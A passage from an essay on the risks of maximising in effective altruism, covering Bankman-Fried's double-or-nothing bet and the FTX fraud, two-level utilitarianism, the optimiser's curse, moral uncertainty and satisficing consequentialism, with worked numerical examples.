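Bankman-Fried said he would take the bet, assuming that the two Earths couldn't affect each other, since otherwise a second one might not double the value. Cowen objected that anyone who kept playing would surely end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried answered that they might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

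Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. The chance of surviving *n* rounds is 0.51^*n*, and a player who survives them all has 2^*n* times what they started with.

| Rounds | Chance of having anything left | Amount left after winning every round | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

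After ten rounds the expected value is 1.22 times the starting amount, but all of it comes from the roughly 1 in 840 chance of winning every round. Each additional round raises the expected value by 2%, so there is no best point to stop, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything.

A defender of expected value doesn't have to accept this bet in real life, because it relies on several assumptions that they can reject.

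The case for playing assumes that twice as much is twice as good. If value instead grows with the square root of the amount, as it did for the second health official in the first example, a round is worth 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for not playing. That official would want a chance of winning above 71%. In December 2020, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that his own utility from money was closer to linear, because he planned to give his money away and the world's problems were so large that his last dollar would do nearly as much good as his first. This is reasonable for a small donor, but much less so for somebody who funds a large share of a small field, where the best projects soon have all the money they can use.

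Someone who gambles with other people's deposits and loses can end up in debt rather than with nothing. If losing leaves the gambler owing as much as they started with, the expected value of one round is (0.51 × 2) − (0.49 × 1), or 0.53 times the starting amount, which makes the bet terrible even for a person who doesn't mind risk. The damage to other people, and to causes that depend on the gambler's reputation, would lower the figure further.

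*The odds are known.* If the true chance of winning is 49%, ten rounds have an expected value of only 0.82. A trader who picks the slightly favourable-looking opportunities out of hundreds will tend to pick ones they have overestimated, just as an employer who hires the top scorer on a test tends to hire someone who was lucky. An apparent edge of two percentage points could easily be a mistake.

All of these errors do more harm when someone repeatedly bets everything. Many gamblers use the Kelly criterion, which maximises the long-run growth rate of their wealth. At these odds, they would stake only 2% of their wealth each time, and after ten losses in a row they would still have 82% of what they started with. But the rule amounts to caring about the logarithm of wealth, so a person whose utility really was linear in wealth would reject it and stake everything.

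Cowen's version removes most of the practical objections by specifying the odds and giving the player a second Earth. Someone who agrees that two Earths are exactly twice as good as one must either keep playing or give up maximising expected value, at least in cases like this. Many people would see this as a good reason to give up maximising expected value.

### Did maximising cause the fraud?

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit with his utilitarianism, under which the only thing that mattered was producing the most good. Her testimony is a more direct link than his acceptance of a thought experiment about two Earths, which isn't evidence that he was willing to steal. She also said he would happily flip a coin that might destroy the world if winning would make it more than twice as good. Kaplan took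 this seriously and referred to the coin flip at the sentencing. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a shorter sentence, but her account of his attitude to risk is close to what he had told Cowen in public.

Bankman-Fried's own statements are less consistent. Days after the bankruptcy, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked him by message whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front. He agreed that a lot of it had, though he later said he had been thinking of corporate public relations. At the trial he denied stealing anything. Neumeister reports that the appeals court found he had used FTX as a "personal piggy bank" to pay for property, political donations and investments. This spending doesn't settle his motive, because people buy influence and make investments for selfish or altruistic reasons.

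In April 2024, MacAskill doubted that Bankman-Fried had carefully calculated that fraud would do the most good. He cited research by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who interviewed many white-collar criminals and found that they seldom weighed the pros and cons before breaking the law. MacAskill has an obvious interest in this explanation, which distances the crime from the ideas he taught. It is still plausible, because fraud is common among people who have no moral theory. The founders of Celsius and Terraform Labs, two other large cryptocurrency businesses that collapsed in 2022, went to prison for fraud and had no known connection to effective altruism. FTX's very poor financial controls would also have made it easy for anybody in charge to misuse money.

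Not everyone who shared Bankman-Fried's ideals behaved as he did. In 2018 about half of Alameda's staff, many of them effective altruists, left after a dispute over how he ran the firm. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that some of those who left had warned the movement's leaders about his character. The movement seems to have failed in an ordinary way, by being slow to investigate a generous donor.

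The collapse of FTX is evidence for Karnofsky's worry, especially since he described the danger beforehand, but reasonable people could still disagree about the cause. How far it should change somebody's mind depends on how much reckless maximising raises the risk of fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any movement with a few very rich donors has a 2% chance of finding a major fraudster among them, and that the chance rises to 6% if its ideas encourage reckless maximising. Somebody who gave Karnofsky's worry a 30% chance of being right before the collapse should then raise this to about 56%. If reckless maximising raised the chance of finding a fraudster only to 3%, they should raise it to about 39%.

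Five months before the collapse, Nielsen suggested a stricter test. If failures keep happening, he argues, something is wrong with the principles, because a principle that people can't put into practice well is a flawed principle. Effective altruists often respond to criticism by treating it as advice on how to do more good, a habit he calls "EA judo". He notes that communists and libertarians defend failed experiments by saying they weren't true communism or true free markets, and that they sometimes have a point. One fraud, however large, doesn't meet Nielsen's test, because it isn't a repeated failure.

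The case is more informative about how moderation can fail. Karnofsky had relied on sensible people to hold the movement back. In 2023 he admitted that he had been becoming less cautious himself before FTX collapsed, partly because some people associated with it seemed to be succeeding with a bolder attitude. So successful risk-takers can make the people around them less cautious, even if those people never do anything dishonest. This could have happened whether or not Bankman-Fried was sincere about his philosophy, as long as others found his success persuasive.

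### After the collapse

Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that he had become more worried about maximising. He would have left most of his post unchanged but made the part about how the movement avoids the dangers much less reassuring. He wasn't sure what to do about the problem. One idea was to get better at identifying harmful people and warning others about them, and he regretted not doing more of this himself. He also hoped to write a detailed case against "hard-core utilitarianism", because he thought effective altruists would change their values only in response to arguments.

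He also concluded that funders should value recruiting people into the movement less, because one of the biggest apparent successes of such recruitment had turned out to be a source of harm. Some readers disagreed, including a community organiser in Berlin, who replied that the movement needed a different kind of recruitment, not less of it. The organiser thought funders had rewarded local groups for attracting talent and money, which pushed the groups to neglect everything else that keeps a community healthy. If the organiser was right, the movement had optimised a measurable proxy for a good community, which is a small version of the mistake Karnofsky described.

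Other leaders responded in similar ways. MacAskill condemned the fraud as soon as the evidence appeared and pointed to earlier writings in which he and others had said that good ends don't justify harmful means. Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped to found the movement, gave the opening address at its Bay Area conference in February 2023 and took up Karnofsky's theme. He argued that the last steps from doing very well to doing the best possible gain little on whatever someone is optimising and can cost a great deal on everything else. Nielsen had earlier quoted Bernadette Young, Ord's partner, making the same kind of judgement about her own life. She was happy to donate 50% of her income, but giving up having a child to raise this to 55% would have cost her more than all the rest. (Aiming for "good enough" as a moral view in its own right goes further than either of them.)

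The most visible changes were to the movement's organisations. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, hired a law firm to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it would pay about $26.8 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its associates in 2022. It also planned to turn its projects into separate organisations and then close, and 80,000 Hours became independent in 2025. Separation limits how far one organisation's legal and financial troubles can spread to the others. It does much less to reduce the risk of relying on a shared donor, and it does not change the movement's idea of maximising the good.

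The movement still describes itself in maximising terms, although the Centre for Effective Altruism's press kit says that many adherents also have other moral commitments. But that describes people who have already joined, and Karnofsky's original worry was that the idea might attract others who don't share those commitments.

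## Can a maximiser answer the objection by maximising better?

A defender of maximising can share most of Karnofsky's fears. If lying to donors and neglecting friends make the world worse, then anyone who does these things for the greater good has failed to maximise it. A competent maximiser would be honest, cautious and open to several moral views, because people who behave this way get better results. One commenter on Karnofsky's post found it odd to attack consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make an act right or wrong, by pointing out that blindly chasing good outcomes leads to bad ones. Those bad outcomes are a consequentialist reason to make decisions in some other way.

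This defence separates the standard for whether an act is right from the method a person should use to choose. The two can easily differ. Trying hard to fall asleep, for example, usually makes it harder.

### Rules for people who miscalculate

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare worked out the best-known version, two-level utilitarianism. In his lecture *Moral Conflicts* (1978), Hare imagines that he has promised his children a picnic on the river, but a lifelong friend from Australia turns up for that one afternoon. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned growing up, such as keeping promises and being kind to friends. When these principles conflict, people need critical thinking, which means finding a judgement they could accept for every situation exactly like this one, including those in which they are the child or the friend. Hare argues that this leads to the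 act-utilitarian answer, which is to do whatever is best for everyone affected.

Hare doesn't want people to think critically all the time. Nobody could drive a car if they had to work out from scratch at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. People under stress also "cook" their calculations, persuading themselves that a lie will do them a lot of good and others little harm, when an impartial observer would see that the indirect harm is much greater.

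Hare also objects to calling moral principles "rules of thumb", because an engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt. If Hare were smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage, he would be sure he ought to lie to the guards. He would still feel guilty, and thinks he would be a morally worse man if he didn't. So a good two-level utilitarian doesn't check before each promise whether keeping it will have the best consequences.

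In a later book, Hare describes an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no bias, who could manage without simple principles, and a "prole", who can't think critically at all. *Philosophers*, an online guide to Hare's work, explains that real people need both kinds of thinking but aren't very good at the archangel's, which is a problem if they need it often. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed. The head of a failing company, for instance, has a duty to be candid with customers and another to protect the staff's jobs. Each such conflict gives people a chance to bias the calculation towards the answer they want.

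The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a similar defence by contrasting naive and prudent utilitarians. A naive utilitarian acts on a first rough calculation, while a prudent one allows for how often such calculations are wrong. Similarly, a good archer allows for the wind rather than aiming straight at the target and missing.

Some invented numbers show how strong this argument can be. Suppose people consider breaking an important promise for the greater good in 1,000 cases, and breaking it would do more good in ten of them. If their calculations are right nine times in ten, they will approve nine of the ten good cases and 99 of the 990 bad ones. A calculation in favour of breaking the promise is therefore correct only one time in 12. A utilitarian who knows this will usually keep the promise whatever the calculation shows, and needs no other moral principle to do so.

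But even with 11 mistakes for every success, breaking promises does more good than harm on average if a success does more than 11 times as much good as a mistake does harm. Anyone who thinks humanity's whole future depends on their project will easily estimate a ratio that high. A prudent utilitarian can reply that calculations involving enormous gains are the least reliable.

### Limits on the aim itself

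In a 2020 encyclopedia article, MacAskill and the philosopher Theron Pummer added a limit to the definition of effective altruism, saying that effective altruists try to do the most good "without violating constraints". They were responding to the objection that people have duties not to harm others, steal or lie, which can outweigh any reason to do the most good. An easy reply is that this counts only against *always* trying to do the most good, which effective altruists don't have to do. MacAskill and Pummer found that reply inadequate because a perfect effective altruist, who was always engaged in the project, might still violate those duties.

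This rules out fraud more firmly than prudence does, because no estimate of the stakes can override it. But accepting it means accepting much of what Karnofsky argued two years later, that the aim of doing the most good needs limits from outside. And someone could respect everyone's rights and still be a bad friend or a narrow thinker.

The constraints are hard to state exactly. John Halstead, commenting on Karnofsky's post, cited MacAskill's own argument that a ban on causing harm would paralyse everybody, because anyone who leaves the house changes the flow of traffic and so foreseeably causes somebody's death. Another commenter answered that most people live by ordinary morality without being paralysed, and a third suspected this was only because they have no consistent version of it. A movement can probably manage with a rough version, since even that would clearly forbid stealing customers'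 deposits.

### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky anticipated the defence in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He thinks being trustworthy and keeping options open probably help with most goals effective altruists might maximise. But he doubts that anyone can argue this well enough to convince nearly everyone in a large movement, and he thinks a minority who rejected it could do a great deal of damage.

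He also considers the argument that correct maximising would avoid any of the harms he fears that are bad by the right standard, and that the rest are perhaps not really harms. He replies, first, that honesty is good in itself as well as useful, and that he would be uncomfortable with an argument for dishonesty even if the reasoning seemed good. A consequentialist could accept this and add honesty to the list of goods to maximise. But a person who maximised honesty would tell one lie to prevent two, which is not what most people mean by being honest.

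Karnofsky's other reply is that spreading a goal can set it back. Suppose a movement persuades 100 people to maximise the good. Ninety-five interpret this prudently and each do one extra unit of good, while the other five interpret it naively and each do 20 units of harm. By its own standard, the movement has made the world worse by five units.

A maximiser can accept even this, and choose what to teach by its effects. If people do more good when they value honesty for its own sake, the maximiser should teach them to do so and keep quiet about the theory. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick used this reasoning in *The Methods of Ethics* to conclude that it may be right to do or privately recommend what it would be wrong to advocate openly, and that this doctrine "should itself be kept esoteric".

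Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses self-effacing theories, whose aims people would achieve better by believing a different theory. As a commenter on Karnofsky's post summarises him, Parfit thought it might not be enough for consequentialists to remind themselves that promises are useful, because their underlying belief would still influence what they did. They might have to forget they had ever held it. But if everybody forgot, nobody could correct the new morality if it became disastrous. Parfit therefore suggested that a few people should keep believing in consequentialism and preserve evidence of the deception. The commenter sometimes thinks this is the purpose of effective altruism.

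The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's version "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it divides people into an elite who know the theory and a public who don't. Williams added that the elite have a problem too, because they usually rely on ordinary honest habits themselves and have to combine those habits with a theory on which the habits are only a means. Hare answered objections of this kind by saying that he did his own moral thinking on two levels, so it must be possible.

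One person may be able to do this, but other people still have to decide whether to trust them. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought people would rightly hesitate to trust somebody who says that the right thing is to maximise expected utility but that doing so always turns out to require integrity. Chappell replied in 2025 that a person can be completely utilitarian and have genuine integrity. Both could be right, because a prudent utilitarian may really be honest, but outsiders can't easily distinguish that person from a naive utilitarian until a lie would be very useful.

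In *The abusability objection* (2023), Chappell questions whether being self-effacing counts against a theory at all. It probably doesn't count against the theory's truth, since believing something true can do harm. But Karnofsky's point holds, because he is asking what a movement should encourage thousands of people to aim for, and a true theory could still be a poor choice.

### The optimiser's curse

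Hare and Chappell both expect people's calculations to be too favourable to whatever they are tempted to do. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too favourable even when nobody is biased.

Suppose ten charities would each do 100 units of good with a grant. An evaluator who doesn't know this estimates each charity's impact separately, with normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 30. The highest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the top-rated charity will appear, on average, to do about 146 units of good (100 + 1.54 × 30) when it would actually do 100.

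Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the same thing happens in general:

1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, or the evaluator would have chosen differently.
2. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's.
3. So the evaluator overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as the best one.
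4. The error for the best option averages zero, so the error for the chosen option averages zero or more.

The effect is smaller when the options really differ. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, evaluators pick the best option 73% of the time and overestimate whichever one they choose by 0.54 standard deviations on average. The original paper gave the average overestimate as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler corrected it in 2007 because their simulation had contained an error.

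An overestimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the top-rated charity is still the best choice. The choice gets worse when some estimates are much less certain than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator choosing among 30 programmes, whose true effects varied around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for half the programmes and 200 for the other, more speculative half. An evaluator who took the highest estimate chose a speculative programme 93% of the time, usually wrongly. One who ignored the speculative half saved nearly twice as many lives.

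Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior, a judgement, made before seeing the estimate, of how good such options usually are and how much they vary. The evaluator then corrects each estimate by keeping only a fraction *α* of its distance from the prior average. This fraction is the variance of the true values divided by the combined variance of true values and errors. In the simulation, *α* is 0.8 for the well-evidenced programmes and 0.2 for the speculative ones, so an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 or 50. Ranking programmes by these corrected values saved more lives on average than any of the other strategies.

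The result depends on the prior. In the example of the ten charities, suppose the evaluator correctly believes that the average charity is worth 100 but has to guess how much charities vary:

| Guess at the standard deviation of true values | *α* | Corrected value of the top-rated charity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 105 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 123 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 142 |

Only the evaluator who guesses that the charities are identical gets the right answer. Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities would come from. As titotal points out, evaluators never see the true effects, so the spread of their estimates reflects both real differences between charities and errors. The estimates may also share errors, which would weaken the optimiser's curse and make the standard correction too large.

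Because of difficulties like these, GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, makes no explicit correction for the curse. But it multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13, since the evidence that deworming raises incomes comes mostly from follow-ups to a single experiment. It also has a fund limited to programmes with strong evidence from randomised trials. titotal approves of the fund but suspects that GiveWell still favours the more uncertain programmes in its other comparisons.

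The correction can be severe for large claims. Suppose true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives, and the uncertainty in any claim is as large as the claim itself. A claim of 100 lives then shrinks to 50, one of 1,000 to about ten, and one of 100,000 to a tenth of a life. Karnofsky argued along these lines on GiveWell's blog in 2011, as a commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* recalls. He thought most people who give according to explicit expected-value formulas adjust their estimates downwards far too little.

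This is a good answer to someone who would break a promise because the future of humanity seems to depend on it. But it assumes that enormous effects are extremely rare. Someone who believes that a few projects shape the whole future will use a prior that allows for such effects, so their estimates will shrink much less.

Shrinking the estimates cannot fix a mistake about what is good. If all ten estimates count only years of healthy life, and something else matters too, they all omit it. Shrinking them by the same proportion does not change their ranking.

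The curse also affects groups. Suppose an action would do 30 units of harm, and ten careful people independently estimate its value, each with an error whose standard deviation is 30. Each has a 16% chance of thinking the action worthwhile, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will, so if any of them can act alone, someone probably will. Kokotajlo mentions this problem, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, as a reason to expect harm from well-meaning utilitarians. A better maximiser would treat the other nine people's restraint as evidence against acting, but that is harder for people who are proud of following arguments that others refuse to follow.

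### Does doubt about the good make maximisers moderate?

Koehler thinks that effective altruists may have avoided the dangers of maximising because they don't know what the good is. People who are confused about their goal hedge their bets and choose actions that look good on several views. They also try not to alienate anyone who might help them to work out the answer. (Koehler compares this to a proposal to make AI systems safe by keeping them uncertain about their objectives.)

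A maximiser doesn't have to respond to doubt in this way, though many people probably do. Suppose a donor is 60% sure that only human welfare matters and 40% sure that only animal welfare does. If each pound does as much good as the last, a pound for humans has an expected value of 0.6 and a pound for animals 0.4, so a maximiser gives everything to humans. If the good done in each cause grows with the square root of the money, a maximiser gives about 69% to humans and 31% to animals. The donor hedges in the second case because of diminishing returns, which hardly affect anyone giving small sums to large causes.

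The answer also changes if the stakes are unequal. If a pound would do 1,000 times as much good for animals, assuming they matter, the maximiser gives them everything despite thinking they probably don't matter. That comparison requires a common scale for the two moral views, and philosophers disagree about how to construct one.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the scale can matter. They compare two options:

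- The safe option has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

They consider three equally likely moral views, which differ on whether there is a limit to how good or bad a future can be. On the view with no limits, a common-sense utopia is worth only 0.0001 of the best feasible future. On the other two it is worth 0.8. The worst future is as bad as the best is good on two of the views, but 10,000 times as bad on the view that limits only how good things can get. The table applies two possible scales to their figures, treating the near-best future as the best and the dystopia as the worst:

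| Moral view | Safe (extinction = 0, best = 1) | Ambitious (same scale) | Safe (worst = 0, best = 1) | Ambitious (same scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Limits on good and bad | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999.3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.53 | −332.7 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The ambitious option is far worse than extinction on the first scale but slightly better than the safe option on the second, even though the ranking of the two options is unchanged under each of the three views.

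Moorhouse and MacAskill find both scales implausible because they depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers discovered around the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone using the first scale would have had to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its previous weight. They consider two other methods more plausible. One equalises the spread of values on each view and makes the safe option slightly better. The other compares the views in pairs, by finding outcomes whose value they seem to agree about, and makes the ambitious option much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't press a firm conclusion, but their example shows that a maximiser with serious moral doubts could still take the gamble.

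### A parliament or a divided budget

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed a way to avoid the common scale. In their imaginary moral parliament, each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain and vote. If the three views in the table had equal numbers of delegates, the safe option would win a simple vote by two to one, however much the third group thought was at stake. But that group might offer to give way on another question in exchange for votes on this one, if the other delegates cared more about that question.

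A funder can also practise worldview diversification, which means dividing its money between several worldviews and trying to use each share to do the most good by that worldview's standards. In a comment on *The best cause will disappoint you*, Alex Berger of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives the optimiser's curse as one reason to find this approach attractive.

Dividing the budget by probability limits the influence of extreme claims. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 1% chance that one cause is 100,000 times as good as the alternatives. A maximiser calculates that the cause is about 1,000 times as good in expectation, and gives it everything. A funder who divides the budget this way gives it 1%, and would give it the same share if the cause were claimed to be only ten times as good. Another commenter on the same post pointed out that this limit disappears if the funder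 pools the views into a single model and then maximises expected value.

But a funder can't divide every decision the way it divides a budget. It has to either take a gamble on humanity's future or decline it, for example. A parliament could vote on that gamble, but the outcome would depend on its voting and bargaining rules, and there is no agreed set. Splitting the budget also limits how much each group can spend but not the methods it uses, so a group with a small share could still deceive people.

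A maximiser could defend either arrangement by its results, as Hare defends keeping promises. If people reason badly about extreme stakes, they may do more good in the long run by refusing to follow that reasoning to its conclusion. This defence is plausible, and it is a reply to anyone who thinks doing the most good would require fraud or cruelty. But the slogan "do the most good" includes none of this, and Karnofsky worried about people who would hear only the slogan. Even people who learned the rest could still be maximising the wrong thing.

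## Is it defensible to aim for good enough?

Somebody who fears that they are maximising the wrong thing could satisfice instead, which means choosing an option that meets a set standard rather than the best one. The economist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing in the 1950s for people who can't compare all their options. Moral philosophers later used the word for a bolder idea that is much harder to defend than Simon's, namely that a person may knowingly turn down a better option because a worse one is good enough.

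### When to stop searching

When Simon wrote *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), economic theory described people who know all their options, can rank every outcome and can calculate which choice is best. He found no evidence that anyone does this in a complicated situation. In the middle of a chess game, for example, the next sixteen moves can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. Simon looked for any move that led to a clearly won position, not necessarily the best move, and needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions.

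A satisficer sets an "aspiration level", examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. The level rises if acceptable options are easy to find and falls if they are hard to find. Simon's example is someone selling a house who must accept or reject each day's offers before seeing the next day's. Suppose, with invented figures, that one offer arrives on each of three days, that each offer is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $20,000, and that the owner has to sell by the third day.

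| Owner's rule | Average price |
|---|---|
| Take the first offer | $15,000 |
| Hold out for $19,000 until the last day | $15,855 |
| Hold out for $15,000 until the last day | $16,875 |
| Best possible rule ($16,250 on day one, $15,000 on day two) | $16,953 |

The best rule is to accept an offer only if it is at least the price the owner could expect to get by waiting. Calculating that price requires knowing the probabilities of all the later offers. A rough minimum set without them does nearly as well, but only if it is chosen sensibly.

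This owner still wants as much money as possible, and would take the higher of two acceptable offers if they arrived together. A maximiser could therefore adopt Simon's method simply because it requires less time and information.

The method also helps people who want several things and don't know how to weigh them. Someone choosing a job can set a minimum for salary, climate and prestige without deciding how much salary to give up for a better climate. An agent that divided its resources this way would not reduce any good on its list to zero, but it would do nothing for a good that nobody had listed.

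### Knowingly choosing less

In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote proposed satisficing consequentialism, which holds that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. Maximising consequentialism seems to ask too much, since it makes going to the cinema wrong whenever the money or time could do more good elsewhere. Most people's moral views are less strict. *Satisficing*, a short article on the subject, gives the example of donating 50% rather than 5%, which seems obviously better but isn't a duty.

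The main objection is that Slote's view also permits people to make things worse for no reason. Suppose a water purifier will save 100 lives if everybody leaves it alone, and saving 90 is good enough. A passer-by could switch it off early and let ten people die, and the outcome would still meet the standard. Raising the standard to 99 would still permit one pointless death, and raising it to 100 would turn the view back into maximising. Bradley (2006) formulated several versions of the view in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* and argued that they all let people prevent a better outcome in this way.

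The philosopher Tim Mulgan devised a more alarming case, which Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), adapts. A trolley with ten people on board is rolling towards a cliff. A bystander can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a man called Bob so that his body falls in front of it. The effort figures below are invented:

| Option | Effort | Net lives saved |
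|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot Bob | 5 | 9 |
| Push the sandbag | 6 | 10 |

If 90% of the possible good is enough, the bystander is allowed to shoot Bob. Maximisers also have to accept some murders in imaginary cases, but as Slater notes, they can reply that those murders lead to the best result. A satisficer who permits the shooting of Bob can't give that reply.

### Counting effort instead of results

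Several philosophers have tried to repair the view. Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, developed one version specifically to answer Bradley. Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing* (2019), looked for a simpler solution and applied the idea of "enough" to the agent's effort rather than to the outcome. His rule has two parts:

1. People must do at least as much good as they could with a certain amount of willpower, the "effort ceiling".
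2. Anyone who chooses to make a greater effort must do as much good as that effort allows.

Under this rule, nobody may switch off the water purifier, because leaving it alone does more good and takes no effort. The rule also gives a plausible answer to a case from the philosopher Joe Horton, in which someone can save one or both of two children from a collapsing building, but only by letting the rubble crush their own arms. They may decline to make this sacrifice, but if they make it, they must save both children, since saving the second requires no further sacrifice.

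Chappell measures the burden of an act by how much willpower it takes rather than by how much the person loses. He imagines somebody who sets up a large donation while sleepwalking and wakes up already half used to the idea. Letting the payment go through costs them as much as deciding to make it, but is much easier. He caps the required effort at the amount a person would need to show adequate concern for others, so selfish people aren't allowed to do less because they find kindness hard.

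The repair deals with pointless waste but is less successful in two other kinds of case, the first of which is ordinary life. Training for a marathon takes willpower that could do more good elsewhere, so the rule seems to forbid it. Chappell considers this the most serious objection. He replies that giving up all such projects for life would be a very heavy burden, but he accepts that someone who could easily do so ought to.

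The other problem is that the view can permit murder. If the effort ceiling is zero, the bystander may do nothing, but may also shoot Bob, because that is the most good anyone can do with five units of effort. Chappell could answer that a decent person would make the slightly greater effort needed to spare Bob, so the ceiling must be at least six. Doing nothing would then be wrong too, which is acceptable if the sandbag needs only a hard push. But if pushing it would be agonising, a ceiling high enough to protect Bob would also require an agonising rescue. Slater argues that the available amendments either permit similar murders or bring back the excessive demands that satisficing was meant to remove.

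*When Enough Is Not Enough Satisficing and Moral Efficiency* proposes a different standard, a high enough ratio of good done to effort required. On its own, this standard wouldn't rule out shooting Bob either. Shooting him saves 1.8 lives per unit of effort and using the sandbag saves about 1.7, so any minimum ratio that allows the sandbag also allows the shooting.

Killing Bob seems wrong because he has a right not to be killed, and that right doesn't depend on how much good or how much effort is enough. A satisficer would have to add it as a separate rule, as MacAskill and Pummer did for effective altruism. Without such a rule, satisficing is a poor safeguard against another FTX, because fraud can also produce a result that somebody considers good enough.

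### Better and worse, without a pass mark

The philosopher Alastair Norcross denies that morality sets a threshold for good enough. On his scalar consequentialism, acts are better or worse than one another, and there is no further moral fact about which are required. If giving 10% of one's income were a duty, moving from 9% to 10% would matter in a way that moving from 10% to 11% did not, even if each step did the same amount of good. Norcross finds such a line arbitrary. His view can't be too demanding because it includes no demands, but it also can't be used to determine whether someone has done their duty.

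In 1982, Samuel Scheffler proposed that people still have duties but may count their own interests more heavily than other people's, up to some limit. If the limit is 100 times, someone whose savings are worth one unit of wellbeing to them may keep the money even if it would bring a stranger 50 units.

Shelly Kagan pointed out that this kind of permission also allows harm. The same person would be allowed to inflict 50 units of harm on a stranger to gain one unit of benefit. A ban on harming others would prevent this, but Scheffler had hoped to do without such bans because he could find no satisfactory reason for them. Here too, a theory that only limits how much good people must do leaves them free to do some terrible things.

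Chappell (2020), in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, argues that the main insights of maximising, satisficing and scalar views are compatible. According to his paper on willpower, people always have most reason to do what is best, but they deserve blame only if they fall below a lower standard. On this view, "good enough" marks the point at which others should stop criticising someone, but no one has reason to prefer it to something better.

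In "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf questions whether a morally perfect life is a good one to want. Her saint does as much good as possible in every action. Someone who spends all their time feeding the hungry has none left to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their tennis backhand. A saint might justify a hobby as a way to do more good, but Wolf thinks that people who value these things only for that reason don't value them in the way that makes them worth having. She concludes that being morally better isn't always a better way to live, but she doesn't conclude that moral standards should be lower.

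Wolf's argument is persuasive as a case against wanting everybody to become a saint. It is less persuasive as advice to someone deciding whether to give up an hour of oboe practice to save a life, because the person whose life is at stake also has projects and hobbies. It also leaves open how much of one's life to reserve for other things, the question Slote and Scheffler were trying to answer.

### Effective altruism as a form of exercise

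David Manheim, who helped classify the variants of Goodhart's law, argued in a 2022 reply to Karnofsky that effective altruism should optimise within limits and stop treating the maximum as its ideal.

Manheim argues that only the research part of MacAskill's definition of effective altruism is maximising, and even that is tentative. The practical work doesn't have to maximise. When people understand a goal imperfectly, pursuing it moderately usually helps a great deal. Beyond some point, pushing harder adds little and can eventually make things worse.

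Karnofsky thought the movement had mostly avoided the harms of maximising, but Manheim disagrees. He thinks the movement steers people towards a few careers that suit very few of them, and so lacks writers, designers and historians. He also objects to holding back money in the hope of finding a better use for it. At the time, GiveWell was short of funds for programmes it rated eight times as effective as giving poor people cash.

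Manheim would like giving to become more like exercise, which some people do professionally and many others do a little of without feeling like failures. He also compares it to saving for retirement, where fund managers try to get the highest return they can for the risk, while most savers just pay in regularly. His evidence is mainly his own experience of the movement, but one newcomer with the kind of background he mentioned replied that the ways into effective altruism did feel narrow.

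Other readers defended maximising. One agreed that it is a mistake to push as hard as possible on a single model of what is good, but argued that no amount of good should be regarded as enough, since somebody who has saved a hundred lives has just as much reason to save the next one. Manheim largely accepted this. He objects instead to the idea that people should do only the best thing, so he isn't a satisficer in Slote's sense.

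Another reader argued that the best opportunities are so much better than excellent ones that finding them justifies heavy spending. Manheim answered that spending 1% of the movement's money on looking for new causes is obviously right, 10% is justifiable and 50% is unreasonable, given how many options people have already examined.

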